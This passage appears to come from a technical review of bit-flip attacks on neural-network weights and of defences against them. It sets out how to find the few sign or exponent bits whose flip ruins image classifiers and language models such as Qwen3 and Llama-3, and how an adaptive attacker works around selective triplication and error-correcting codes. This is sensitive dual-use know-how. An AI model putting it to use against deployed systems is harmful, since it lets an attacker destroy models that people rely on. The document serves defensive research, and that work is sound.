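H is the Hessian, a table whose entry Hᵢⱼ gives how fast the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, applied this to flips of the sign bit in floating-point weights. Such a flip turns a weight θ into −θ, a change of −2θ. With the gradient near zero and the interactions between weights left out, the damage is

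½ × (−2θ)² × Hᵢᵢ = 2θ²Hᵢᵢ

So a weight is dangerous if it is large and the loss curves sharply in its direction.

The Hessian of a network with 11 million weights has about 121 trillion entries, too many to compute. Pranto and colleagues use only its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, which they estimate with Hutchinson's method. The method takes a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, computes vᵀHv by differentiating the loss twice, and averages the result over several such vectors. For a Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 4), the vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 4. Their average, 6, equals the trace, 2 + 4.

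Computing the trace separately for each layer would rank the layers, but it wouldn't show which weights account for a layer's rank. Some evidence suggests that the trace reflects bit-flip damage. Pranto and colleagues changed the training of a small handwritten-digit classifier so that the trace fell from about 124 to 87. The share of weights in which a single flip could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth fell from 48% to 39%.

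### Relevance, and a toy layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation comes from explainable AI, the study of why a network gave a particular answer. It starts from the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i has output aᵢ and feeds neuron j through weight wᵢⱼ, the share that travels back along that weight is

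R(i←j) = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The shares add up to Rⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same. Soroush and colleagues use these shares to choose which weights to triplicate. They add a small constant to the denominator in fully connected layers, to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and give positive weights extra influence in convolutional layers. They criticise earlier rankings for depending on input data, but relevance also depends on it, since the formula contains the neuron outputs aᵢ.

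The methods can give different results even for a single neuron with three weights. Suppose the neuron sums its weighted inputs, its correct output is 0.7, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights and inputs below produce an output of exactly 0.7.

| Weight | Value | Input | Contribution | Loss after a sign flip | Relevance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
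| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 2.14 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.00 | −1.43 |

Ranking the weights by magnitude gives the order A, C, B. Curvature reverses it to B, C, A. Here Hᵢᵢ is the square of the input, so 2θ²Hᵢᵢ gives the exact losses in the table. Relevance, from the highest share down, gives B, A, C, which puts C last even though flipping it does far more damage than flipping A. The gradient can't rank the weights because the output is already correct, so all three gradients are zero.

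If the inputs are instead 3.0, 0.1 and 1.0, and the correct output changes to match, curvature gives the order A, C, B, the same as magnitude. A magnitude ranking needs no data and doesn't change with the inputs, so it can be right for some inputs and wrong for others.

Soroush and colleagues compared ways of ranking weights by flipping bits in the top weights of each ranking. In AlexNet on handwritten digits and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, flips in the weights ranked highest by relevance did the most damage, flips in those ranked highest by magnitude did less, and random flips did the least. The researchers did not test rankings based on gradients or curvature, so it remains unclear whether relevance is better than those.

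### Magnitude and position

Galil and colleagues' attack, Deep Neural Lesion, chooses weights by both their magnitude and their location in the network. The basic version doesn't run the network. It sorts all weights in the first ten layers by absolute value and flips the signs of the largest. In convolutional networks, it picks at most one weight from each kernel, the small grid of weights that a filter applies to one patch of its input.

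The formula 2θ²Hᵢᵢ supports choosing weights by magnitude, because flipping the largest weights does the most harm if curvature is about the same throughout a layer. The case for focusing on early layers is mostly experimental. Galil and colleagues offer only the intuition that a disturbance near the input can grow as it passes through every later layer. The whole search requires reading the weights only once, whereas progressive bit search runs the network repeatedly for every flip.

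ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, is a good test of position because its largest weights are in the later layers. Galil and colleagues restricted the attack to different groups of layers and measured the share of the original accuracy that it removed:

| Layers the attacker may use | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| First 100 | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.42% | 0.48% |
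| First 10 | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First 2 | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| First only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| Last 5 | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.46% | 1.14% |

Ranking this network's weights by magnitude alone would have put harmless ones at the top. The first flip does the same damage whether the attacker can choose from the first two layers or from ten, but it does less if the attacker is limited to the first layer. The most damaging weight to flip is therefore almost certainly in the second layer.

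A stronger version of the attack uses one forward and one backward pass on a random input, such as an image of pure noise. It scores each weight by

S = |θ| + |θg + ½θ²g²|

where g is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs, and g² is a rough substitute for the curvature. Using the sum of outputs avoids the need for a correct label. It also avoids the near-zero gradients of a trained network's loss.

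With this version, one sign flip removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, and two removed 99.8%, reducing it from 80.4% to less than 0.2%. Two flips with the basic version removed only 6.6%. The paper's tables are inconsistent for larger numbers of flips, with one reporting a 99.7% reduction after eight flips and another only 51.9% after ten. Using the gradient doesn't always help. On EfficientNetV2-S, ten flips removed 90.7% of the accuracy with the basic version but 12.8% with the version that uses the gradient.

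Random flips do far less damage than chosen ones. Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers and found that flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently lower accuracy in many of them, although 16 lost at least half their accuracy. With ten chosen flips, 43 of the 48 lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

The argument from magnitude depends on how the computer stores the weights. In the 8-bit format described earlier, flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, not −5. The flip moves every weight in a layer by the same distance, 128 steps, so magnitude gives no reason to prefer one weight in the layer over another, though the steps are larger in a layer with a larger maximum weight. Galil and colleagues report that their attack also works on 8-bit models, but their derivation does not explain why.

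### Single weights in language models

Galil and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts language model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Two sign flips, one in an expert in layer 1 and one in an expert in layer 3, reduced its score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%. The model kept repeating the same sentence instead of answering.

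Damaging two experts ruins the model's output even though most tokens never pass through them. This is probably because later tokens draw on the model's internal record of earlier ones, so a few corrupted tokens can spoil the rest. In a related test, a single exponent flip damaged an expert that handled only 4.14% of the tokens, and the output was still gibberish from the first word.

Whether early layers matter most depends on the model. Limiting the attack to the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced the flips needed from seven to two. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it.

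Researchers studying how language models work had already found weights like these. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), resetting one normalisation weight in LLaMA2-13B to its initial value raised the model's perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Changing the weight at the same position one layer earlier had no effect.

Later work named the most influential individual weights "super weights". Researchers usually find them by running text through the model, looking for abnormally large values inside it, and tracing these back to the weights that produce them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated this with 1,000 passages on OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters. Nine positions produced the largest values for every passage, and only 58 did so for at least one passage.

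They then set known super weights to zero in five models. Zeroing one weight cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing three had the same effect on Llama-3-8B. OLMo-7B still scored 60.5%, down from 73.3%, but its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. A model can evidently lose nearly all its ability to write text and still score well above guessing on multiple-choice questions, which matters for anyone who uses them to build a ranking.

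Magnitude was a poor predictor of a weight's importance here. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights of the type that usually contains super weights, with no measurable effect. Those two weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were larger than the ones in OLMo-1B. The researchers did not trace the abnormal values in these five models, so the models may still have super weights elsewhere. The experiments also zeroed weights instead of flipping bits, although a sign flip changes a weight by twice as much as zeroing it.

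### A few fixed weak points, or many

If the same nine positions dominate whatever the text, a defender could prevent the easiest attacks by protecting them. Liu and colleagues found less consistent targets when they attacked ResNet-20. They ran progressive bit search on three random batches of images, for 20 flips each. All three attacks reduced accuracy to chance. Each concentrated on a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network has many vulnerable points, that the attacker's data determines which ones he finds, and that watching a few layers chosen in advance will miss attacks.

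Three runs on one small network are weak evidence. If each attack had picked five of 20 layers at random, the expected number of layers common to all three would be only 0.3, so the result shows little more than that the attacker does not need any particular layer. The flips chosen with one batch ruined accuracy on images in general, so their effect did not depend on that batch. The choice of batch affected which of several destructive sets the search found. In the DeepHammer experiments, three different sets of flips ruined VGG-16, which is consistent with this explanation.

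Deep Neural Lesion, by contrast, suggests that the most sensitive weights can form a stable group, since its basic version uses no data and always picks the same weights. Galil and colleagues also repeated the one-pass version with ten different random inputs on five networks, and the damage barely varied. A network can have a small, stable group of extremely sensitive weights and also many other combinations that are nearly as harmful. Progressive bit search can settle on any of these, and nothing in its design makes it find the stable group first.

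The number of weak points also depends on which bit flips. Pranto and colleagues tested single flips in floating-point networks and found that roughly 38% to 48% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip could remove more than a tenth of the accuracy. Nearly all of these damaging bits were high exponent bits. That is why a network can have millions of fragile weights and still survive 100,000 random sign flips. For floating-point models, the list of sensitive weights can realistically be short only if something else limits the damage from exponent flips.

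The two groups also disagree about layers. Pranto and colleagues consider the layers near the output most sensitive, and in large networks they apply their training method only to those layers. Their own counts don't clearly support this. In LeNet, 66% of the weights in the convolutional layers near the input were fragile, compared with 48% in the fully connected layers near the output. The shares were almost equal in ResNet-50, and only ResNet-18 had a slightly higher share near the output.

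Vulnerability also varies greatly between models. One flip removed 99.7% of the accuracy of the smallest vision transformer that Galil and colleagues tested, while ten flips removed only about a third of ResNet-152's. A model that looks safe under one search may still be vulnerable, as with Gemma-2-2B in the single-flip tests described earlier. A defender who finds no dangerous weights may therefore have used the wrong ranking for that model.

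### Average harm and the worst combination

A ranking for random errors has to consider how likely an error is to strike each part of the network. That likelihood is irrelevant to an attacker, who chooses where to strike. Suppose feature map A accounts for 10% of a network's multiplications, and 2% of errors in it change the answer. Map B accounts for 0.1% of the multiplications, but half the errors in it change the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives A a vulnerability of 0.002 and B 0.0005, so a defender against random errors should protect A first. An attacker would target B, because an error there is more likely to change the answer.

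Averaging within a part has a similar effect. If a layer has a million weights and a bit flip in only one of them would ruin the network, random trials will probably never hit that weight, and the layer will look safe. In the figures above, random errors did 76% of their harm in 30% of the feature maps, whereas an attacker ruined ResNet-50 by changing two of its roughly 25 million weights.

Mahmoud and colleagues assumed that error-correcting memory protects the stored weights, and studied transient errors in the arithmetic, each of which corrupts one neuron. By contrast, a flipped weight in a filter persists and affects the whole feature map that the filter produces, an average of 418 neurons in ResNet-50. A feature map that tolerates one wrong neuron may therefore not tolerate a flipped weight.

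Even a perfect ranking of single flips can be wrong for combinations of flips, because their effects can add up or cancel out. In the toy layer, B and C are the two most harmful weights. Flipping B lowers the output by 3 and flipping C raises it by 2, so flipping both leaves an error of only 1 and a loss of 0.5, less than either flip causes alone. The worst pair is A and B, with a loss of 5.78, although A is the least harmful weight by itself. A single-flip ranking omits the interaction term in the second-order estimate, which for two sign flips is 4θᵢθⱼHᵢⱼ. This term is −6 for B and C and +1.2 for A and B.

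The same thing happens in real networks. Two flips removed 81.3% of the accuracy of MobileNetV3-Large. When Galil and colleagues also flipped the next-largest weight, which was in the same kernel as an earlier flip, the loss shrank to 47.0%. When they instead flipped the next-largest weight from a different kernel, the loss grew to 94.0%. Their attack therefore flips only one weight per kernel. Two flips in one kernel tend to offset each other because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and the large weights in an edge-detecting kernel often have opposite signs.

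Progressive bit search deals with part of this problem because it starts each round from the damaged network. A defender can run the search on many different batches of data and collect all the bits it finds. This comes closer to identifying the bits that an attacker would want than averaging over random errors does. But each run follows one greedy path and returns only a handful of bits, so the list may miss weights like A, which are harmless until another weight has changed.

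## Protecting only the most sensitive parts

A defender with a sensitivity ranking can save memory by giving extra protection only to the highest-ranked parts of the network. Two extra copies of an 8-bit ResNet-18 take up 23.4 megabytes, whereas two extra copies of 1% of its weights take up 0.234 megabytes. But an attacker can still flip bits in the other 99%, so the value of selective hardening depends on how much damage those flips can do.

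### From a ranking to a protected set

The defender ranks the parts of the network by sensitivity, chooses how many to protect, and stores those redundantly. The system then corrects the protected parts each time it reads them or at regular intervals. Soroush and colleagues decide in advance to protect 1% of the weights. A defender can instead inject simulated faults and keep protecting more parts until accuracy stays above a chosen limit.

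Redundant storage usually means keeping two extra copies of the chosen weights in ordinary memory and taking a majority vote. The defender can instead keep one clean copy in protected memory and have the system repeatedly write it over the working copy. This takes half the extra space and is safer, because an attacker can defeat a vote by making the same flip in two copies but can't alter the protected copy. His flips in the chosen weights last only until the next restoration. For 1% of ResNet-18's weights, the clean copy takes up 117 kilobytes, which fits in an ordinary processor's cache.

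Error-correcting codes can replace copies. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) computes check bits for the most sensitive layers and stores them in the low-order bits of less sensitive weights, where small changes hardly affect the output. The scheme needs no extra memory, but it only has room to protect about 48% of the weights.

A selective scheme also has to record which weights it protects. Each position among 11.7 million weights takes 24 bits to record, so a plain list of 1% of them takes 351 kilobytes, more than the two extra copies of those weights. Recording the gaps between successive positions takes less space, but if the weights are scattered at random, no encoding averages less than about 118 kilobytes. The list needs protection as well, because an attacker who corrupts it could make the system "correct" the wrong weights. A defender who protects whole layers, or the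 same bit of every weight, doesn't need a list.

### Layers, channels, neurons, weights and bits

Whole layers are the simplest unit to protect. Rahaman and colleagues flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time, measure the drop in accuracy, and protect the most fragile layers first. But this protects more weights than necessary, because a fragile layer also contains many harmless ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that hold the most dangerous 1% of weights make up 24.8% of the network.

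Protection can also target smaller units, such as channels and neurons. Mahmoud and colleagues ranked feature maps, each produced by one channel, and according to *FitAct* (2021) they duplicated the most vulnerable computations to detect faults. Soroush and colleagues describe two designs that triplicate neurons. One, by Bertoa and colleagues, adds 56% overhead. The other, by Ruospo and colleagues, ranks neurons by the average size of their outputs and triplicates a fixed percentage. Soroush and colleagues object that this ranking ignores how a neuron's importance changes with the input. Protecting individual weights is more precise than protecting channels or neurons, but it requires a list of the weights' positions.

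A defender can also protect only some bits of each weight. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* singles out sensitive positions such as the exponent bits. Soroush and colleagues criticise this approach because the other bits of the same weight stay vulnerable. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, and flipping the next bit changes it by 64. If only the top bit is protected and damage grows in proportion to the change in the weight, an attacker would need about twice as many flips to do the same damage.

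Rahaman and colleagues therefore protect the top three to five bits in their chosen layers. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 12% of the bits in those layers flipped at random. Accuracy was 76.5% with three protected bits per weight and 80.9% with four, compared with 82.8% without faults.

Much of the early work on selective hardening concerned accelerator circuits, and some of it used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites a 2018 study of the subject by Libano and colleagues. *FitAct* mentions a relaxed form of TMR for such chips and warns that hardening selected nodes often covers too few faults. The design by Bertoa and colleagues deals with stuck-at faults, in which a signal always has the same value, rather than flips in stored weights.

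In 2019, Li and colleagues published D2NN, which duplicates part of a network's computation and compares the results. *DeepDyve* cites it as achieving 60% coverage on CIFAR-10 with 40% extra computation. If every part of the network were equally sensitive, duplicating 40% of the computation would detect about 40% of the errors caused by faults, so choosing what to duplicate gained only about 20 percentage points. The same research group turned to checker networks in 2020.

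### Copying one bit of every weight

Instead of choosing weights, a defender can keep two extra copies of the most important bit of every weight. In the 8-bit format this is the top bit, and in floating-point formats the simplest choice is the sign. With b bits per weight, the extra storage is 2/b:

| Bits per weight | Extra storage for two copies of one bit |
|---|---|
| 8 | 25% |
| 16 | 12.5% |
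| 32 | 6.25% |

For the 8-bit ResNet-18, the copies take up 2.9 megabytes, or 25% of the size of the weights. Restricting the copies to 1% of the weights reduces this to 29 kilobytes, but the defender then also needs a list of those weights' positions, which is about four times as large as the copies.

Galil and colleagues point out that storing several copies of every sign bit and taking a majority vote would force an attacker to corrupt most copies of a bit at once. This would stop their basic attack on floating-point networks, which flips only sign bits, unless the attacker made twice as many flips. It would not protect the exponent bits, which the attacker could target instead.

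Whether sign flips or exponent flips do more damage depends on the model. In ResNet-18, ten sign flips removed 70.6% of the accuracy, while ten flips of the highest exponent bit removed 99.9%. In EfficientNet-B0, sign flips removed 95.8% and exponent flips removed 37.4%.

Exponent flips did more damage than sign flips in all three reasoning language models that Galil and colleagues tested. Flipping one chosen exponent bit in the first five blocks reduced each model's accuracy on mathematics questions to 0%. Even an exponent flip in a randomly chosen weight cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%. Storing copies of only the sign bits would therefore leave these models open to an attack that flips one exponent bit.

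Copying the highest exponent bit as well would prevent the most extreme changes. In the standard 16-bit and 32-bit formats, this bit is 0 for any number smaller than 2 in absolute value. As long as it stays 0, flips in the other exponent bits cannot push the weight to 2 or above. Without this protection, one flip turns a 32-bit weight of 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Storing two extra copies of both bits adds 25% to the size of a 16-bit model and 12.5% to that of a 32-bit one. The attacker could still change 0.05 to 0.8 with one flip, and enough changes of that size might ruin a network.

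### Tripling the most relevant 1%

Soroush and colleagues tested selective triplication on two networks with 32-bit weights, AlexNet on handwritten digits and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They calculated each weight's relevance, the share of the output it accounts for, and triplicated the top 1%. They then simulated faults at several error rates.

AlexNet lost at most 2% accuracy with this protection. Triplicating the largest 1% of weights instead let accuracy fall below 30%, and triplicating a random 1% did worse. The three approaches ranked in the same order on VGG-16. The paper reports that its method improved AlexNet's reliability by more than 60% at an error rate of 10⁻⁴.

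The error rate here is the number of flips divided by the number of weights, so 10⁻⁴ means one flip per 10,000 weights. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so this rate gives about 6,000 flips. If these fall at random, about 5,940 land on weights that the scheme doesn't protect.

A further experiment measured how much extra memory each method needs to keep the loss of accuracy within 5% at this error rate. Full triplication added 200%. Choosing by magnitude added 21% for AlexNet and 16% for VGG-16, and choosing by relevance added 1% for both. The 1% figure is too low if it means extra storage, because two more copies of 1% of the weights take up 2%, not counting any list of their positions. Even at 2%, choosing by relevance would add far less memory than choosing by magnitude.

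The type of fault probably favoured relevance. The published algorithm flips bit 29 of a 32-bit number, counting from zero, which is the second-highest exponent bit. That bit is a 1 in almost any weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which effectively removes it from the network. Relevance ranks by contribution to the output, so it is well suited to predicting the effect of a missing weight. Flipping the next higher bit would instead make the weight enormous, and a single such flip among the unprotected 99% could ruin the network.

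It is also unclear which weights the faults struck. The algorithm injects them only into the weights chosen for triplication, where a vote would correct a fault in one copy however the weights were ranked, so this cannot explain why ranking by magnitude did so much worse than ranking by relevance. Soroush and colleagues describe the faults in the memory comparison as random. Neither test had an attacker search the unprotected weights for damaging flips, so the results are evidence about tolerance of random faults, not about security.

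### Shielding weights from progressive bit search

Galil and colleagues did test selective protection against an attack. They used their own ranking to choose which weights to protect, then ran progressive bit search with one to ten flips, three times for each number of flips. The table gives the average share of the original accuracy that the attack removed:

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% of weights protected |
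|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |

The smaller budget is only 100 weights in ResNet-18 and 250 in ResNet-50. It halves the attack's effect on ResNet-50 but reduces the effect on ResNet-18 by a third, although Galil and colleagues write that it halves the effect on both.

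They also claim that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model they tried, but the result for MobileNet-V2 contradicts this. With 30,000 of its weights protected, it still lost 44.30% of its accuracy, which would reduce a starting accuracy of about 72% to 40%. Protecting only 30 weights made almost no difference. MobileNet-V2 is a compact network, and a fixed percentage may be the wrong budget for a network whose damage is less concentrated in a few weights.

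The paper does not state whether the attacker could search again after the defender chose which weights to protect. If he picked his flips on the unprotected network and then lost those that fell on protected weights, the test measures how far the two rankings overlap. If he searched only among the weights he could still change, it measures what an adaptive attacker can do.

The ResNet-18 result supports the first reading. A new search among the other 99% of the weights should have found flips that did some damage, but the average reduction was 0.00%. Galil and colleagues also present the experiment chiefly as evidence that their ranking finds the weights that progressive bit search attacks, which is what an overlap test would show. The near-zero figures in the table therefore probably apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

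Their other experiment tested random flips on 16 networks that lost at least half their accuracy when 100,000 random sign bits flipped. Protecting even a small share of the weights, starting with the largest in magnitude, greatly reduced the damage, whereas protecting a random 20% hardly helped. A good ranking is therefore valuable against random errors, which don't move to other weights when the defender protects some of them.

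### The fewest flips outside the protected set

An attacker who knows which bits are protected can look for others. Let S be the set of protected bits, and let m(S) be the smallest number of flips outside S that achieves his goal:

m(S) = min { |F| : F contains no bit of S, and flipping all of F achieves the goal }

Here |F| is the number of bits in F. Without protection, the minimum is k. If the attacker cannot flip any bit in S, he needs m(S) flips. Adding bits to S can raise m(S) but never lower it.

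If the defender triplicates only S, the attacker can still change a protected bit by flipping two of its three copies. He then needs at most 2k flips, because he can repeat his original attack with two flips for each protected bit. He may need fewer if m(S) is below 2k or if an attack that mixes protected and unprotected bits takes fewer flips. Selective triplication therefore never forces more flips than full triplication does.

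DeepHammer reports three destructive sets of bits in VGG-16, the smallest with 13 bits and the next with 18. If the sets have no bits in common, protecting all 13 bits of the smallest makes the attacker use the set of 18, which adds five flips and 16 seconds to the attack.

Rahaman and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in ResNet-18 on ImageNet when they protected 10% of the weights and ran progressive bit search for 500 flips. Their code corrected every error in the protected layers, but accuracy was only 1.5% because the remaining flips landed in the unprotected 90% of the network. Across the six networks and datasets they tested, between 76% and 100% of the flips landed on protected weights, so at most about 120 of the 500 caused this loss of accuracy. Even a small number of flips outside the protected weights can be enough, since 13 well-chosen flips can ruin an unprotected ResNet-18.

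The same protection worked on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 kept 94.9% accuracy instead of falling to 10.1%. However, most of the attack's 500 flips hit bits that the code could correct. A search that avoided the protected layers from the start would be a harder test.

The attacker's goal also affects which bits belong in S. To make a network misclassify one class as another, the T-BFA attack concentrates on the final layer, where 97% of its flips landed in tests by Rahaman and colleagues. When they protected that layer in ResNet-50, the attack's average success rate over 132 pairs of ImageNet classes fell from about 98% to about 8%. A defender who protected only the early layers, because damage there ruins accuracy fastest, might have no protection against this attack.

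Some attacks don't need to flip particular bits. CoarseHammer works with a flip anywhere in certain small groups of high-precision numbers, and a memory model by Abumandour and colleagues shows how much this helps. Suppose the attacker has scanned 1,000 physical pages and 33 bits per million can flip. The chance of being able to flip one particular bit is about 1,000 × 0.000033, or 3%. If any of 500 bits on a page will do, the attacker is almost certain to succeed.

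If the defender protects half of those 500 bits, the attacker's chance of success is still above 99.9%. It falls to about 15% only when the defender protects 495 of them. Against this attack, it makes more sense to protect all the biases and normalisation weights than only the most sensitive ones. They make up a tiny part of most networks, so protecting them all adds little overhead.

### Repeated rounds of attack and protection

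A defender, like an attacker, can search repeatedly for vulnerable bits. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) selects the bits to protect by running progressive bit search on a copy of the network until accuracy is close to chance. It then records the flipped bits, restores the network and searches again, skipping every bit found before. This repeats until there are as many bits as the defender wants to protect.

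Every successful round finds another set of bits that can ruin the network, and no bit appears in more than one set. Zhou and colleagues protect every bit in these sets. To stop all these attacks, a defender has to protect at least one bit from each set, and usually more, because the remaining bits may still do serious damage.

A chip that supports their scheme keeps moving the memory rows that contain protected bits. Copying a row restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to start hammering again, even if he knows where the row has gone. The scheme uses no redundant copies or voting, reserves no memory, and adds 0.02% to the chip's area.

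Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulation against an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacker tries one set of bits, sees that accuracy hasn't changed, and searches for another. After trying all the protected bits, the attacker moves on to unprotected ones. In VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of protected bits from 2,000 to 8,000 meant the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 protected bits, the attacker's chosen flips did about as little damage as random ones.

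This result is the best evidence that repeated rounds can raise m(S) substantially. Zhou and colleagues say the 24,000 bits are about 4% of the model, but that would imply only 75,000 8-bit weights. A standard VGG-11 has millions, so the true share is probably much smaller, which would make the result more impressive.

Their comparison with other defences is less informative. An unprotected ResNet-20 fell to 10.90% accuracy after 20 flips, while the protected one kept its full 91.71% after 1,150. But Zhou and colleagues had protected 1,150 bits, and the attacker used all his attempts on those. An attacker who already knew which bits were protected would skip them, so only the additional flips he needs outside S measure how well the defence works against him.

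The evidence also comes from one kind of search, so the number of flips that search needs outside S is only an upper limit on m(S). The one-pass attack by Galil and colleagues ruined ResNet-50 with fewer flips than progressive bit search needed. A defender could add to S the bits found by several attacks, including targeted attacks, but would still have no guarantee against an untried one.

The number of bits this scheme can protect depends on how fast the chip can swap rows. Each swap takes 270 nanoseconds and has to happen before the attacker has accessed the neighbouring row often enough to flip a bit. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, if every protected bit is in a different row, the limit is about 28,000 bits for memory in which a flip takes 4,000 accesses. The limit falls to 14,000 bits at 2,000 accesses and 7,000 at 1,000, both below the 24,000 bits that VGG-11 needed. Newer memory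 tends to need fewer accesses per flip, so the scheme can usually protect fewer bits in it.

### Language models

The random-flip trials in *Rotated Robustness* suggest that some language models have few bits whose failure is fatal by itself. Suppose that one fatal bit caused each of the 26 collapses in 500 trials on OPT-125M, where every bit had a 0.0003 chance of flipping. If the model has n such bits, then

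1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ = 26/500

which gives n ≈ 180. Protecting 180 bits would cost almost nothing. Finding them by random trials would be slow, though, because any given bit has only a 14% chance of flipping at least once in 500 trials.

The choice of ranking can decide whether such protection works. Rahaman and colleagues tested their scheme against AttentionBreaker, an attack that searches for a few sign bits that, when flipped, make a language model produce nonsense. When they ranked layers by the magnitude of their weights, the scheme never protected the small attention matrices (the parts that relate one token to others) that the attack mainly targets, and the model collapsed as if it had no defence. When they used a score that multiplies each weight by its gradient, the scheme selected these matrices even when it could protect only 10% of the weights.

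One error-correcting code for language models groups the top four bits of each of 12 weights and adds 88 check bits to these 48. That is 1.83 extra bits per protected bit, slightly fewer than triplication's two. The code can correct any 12 errors in a group, so an attacker must flip at least 13 bits to defeat it, compared with two for triplication. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in a group, and the code corrects them all.

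In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten sign flips reduced accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 71.0% to 27.0%, about the level of guessing. The scheme restored the original weights exactly, even after more than a million sign flips. In Qwen2-0.5B, 26 flips ruined the unprotected model. With protection, an attacker who knew how the code grouped the weights needed about 600 flips, 23 times as many, to do the same damage. When a secret key hid the grouping by assigning weights to groups at random, an attacker without the key did no lasting damage even with 1,300 flips.

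The main experiments assume that no errors strike the layers that hold the hidden check bits. In a separate test with random errors in those layers too, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still had 89.3% accuracy at an error rate of 12%, compared with 10.8% without protection. This is encouraging for random faults, but an attacker could concentrate bit flips on the layers with the check bits.

The guarantee against sign flips also applies only to the protected layers. Rahaman and colleagues' adaptive attacker chooses sign flips by their effect after correction. No such flips can succeed in protected layers, but he could still look for damaging flips in the layers that the scheme doesn't protect. The tests neither protected nor injected faults into the embedding and output matrices, which convert tokens to numbers and back. No one has measured how many flips in the unprotected parts it would take to ruin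 a language model.

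## Spreading one neuron's work over several

Voting, error-correcting codes and clean copies all rely on something outside the network to correct a wrong bit. A defender can also build redundancy into the network's own arithmetic, so that even an undetected fault does less damage. The simplest way is to replace an influential neuron with several identical ones that each do a share of its work.

### Splitting one neuron

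Take a neuron with output h and an outgoing weight v to some neuron in the next layer. It adds vh to that neuron's sum. The defender replaces it with m copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, and divides every outgoing weight by m. Each copy still outputs h, so together they add

m × (v/m) × h = vh

and the network's answers don't change. With 8-bit weights, v/m may not be a whole number, but the shares can be unequal. A stored weight of 5 becomes 3 and 2.

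Suppose a bit flip in one copy's incoming weight changes that copy's output by δ. The next neuron then receives vh + (v/m)δ instead of the vh + vδ it would have received without splitting, so the error is m times smaller.

Splitting a neuron does not reduce the effect of a top-bit flip in an outgoing weight, because the flip moves any 8-bit weight by 128 steps, however small the weight is. If the layer's step size (its scale) is s and the neuron's output is h, the flip changes the next neuron's sum by 128sh with or without splitting.

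For an example with m = 2, let both layers have a step size of 0.01. The neuron has an incoming weight of −0.30 on an input of 2, and its other inputs add 2.60, so it outputs 2.00. Its outgoing weight is 0.40. A top-bit flip turns the incoming weight into 0.98, which raises the output to 4.56. A top-bit flip in the outgoing weight turns 0.40 into −0.88, or turns one copy's 0.20 into −1.08. The table gives the total that reaches the next neuron:

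| Top bit flipped in | One neuron | Two copies, same step size | Two copies, outgoing step size halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An incoming weight | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| An outgoing weight | −1.76 | −1.76 | −0.48 |

The quantization step size depends on the layer's largest weight, so splitting one neuron usually doesn't change the step size. To halve it, the defender must split every neuron with an outgoing weight above half the maximum, then requantize the whole layer with the smaller step.

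If the neuron's function only replaces negative sums with zero, the defender can instead divide the incoming weights and the bias by m and leave the outgoing weights unchanged. Flips in outgoing weights then do 1/m of the damage, but flips in incoming weights do as much damage as before.

Progressive bit search would adapt to the split even if the attacker didn't know about it. The gradient for each copy's incoming weights falls to 1/m of its old value, while the gradient for the outgoing weights stays the same. The search therefore tends to move to the outgoing weights, where splitting gives no protection. An attacker who knows about the split can restore the full effect of a flip in an incoming weight by repeating it in all m copies, which are easy to recognise because their incoming weights are identical.

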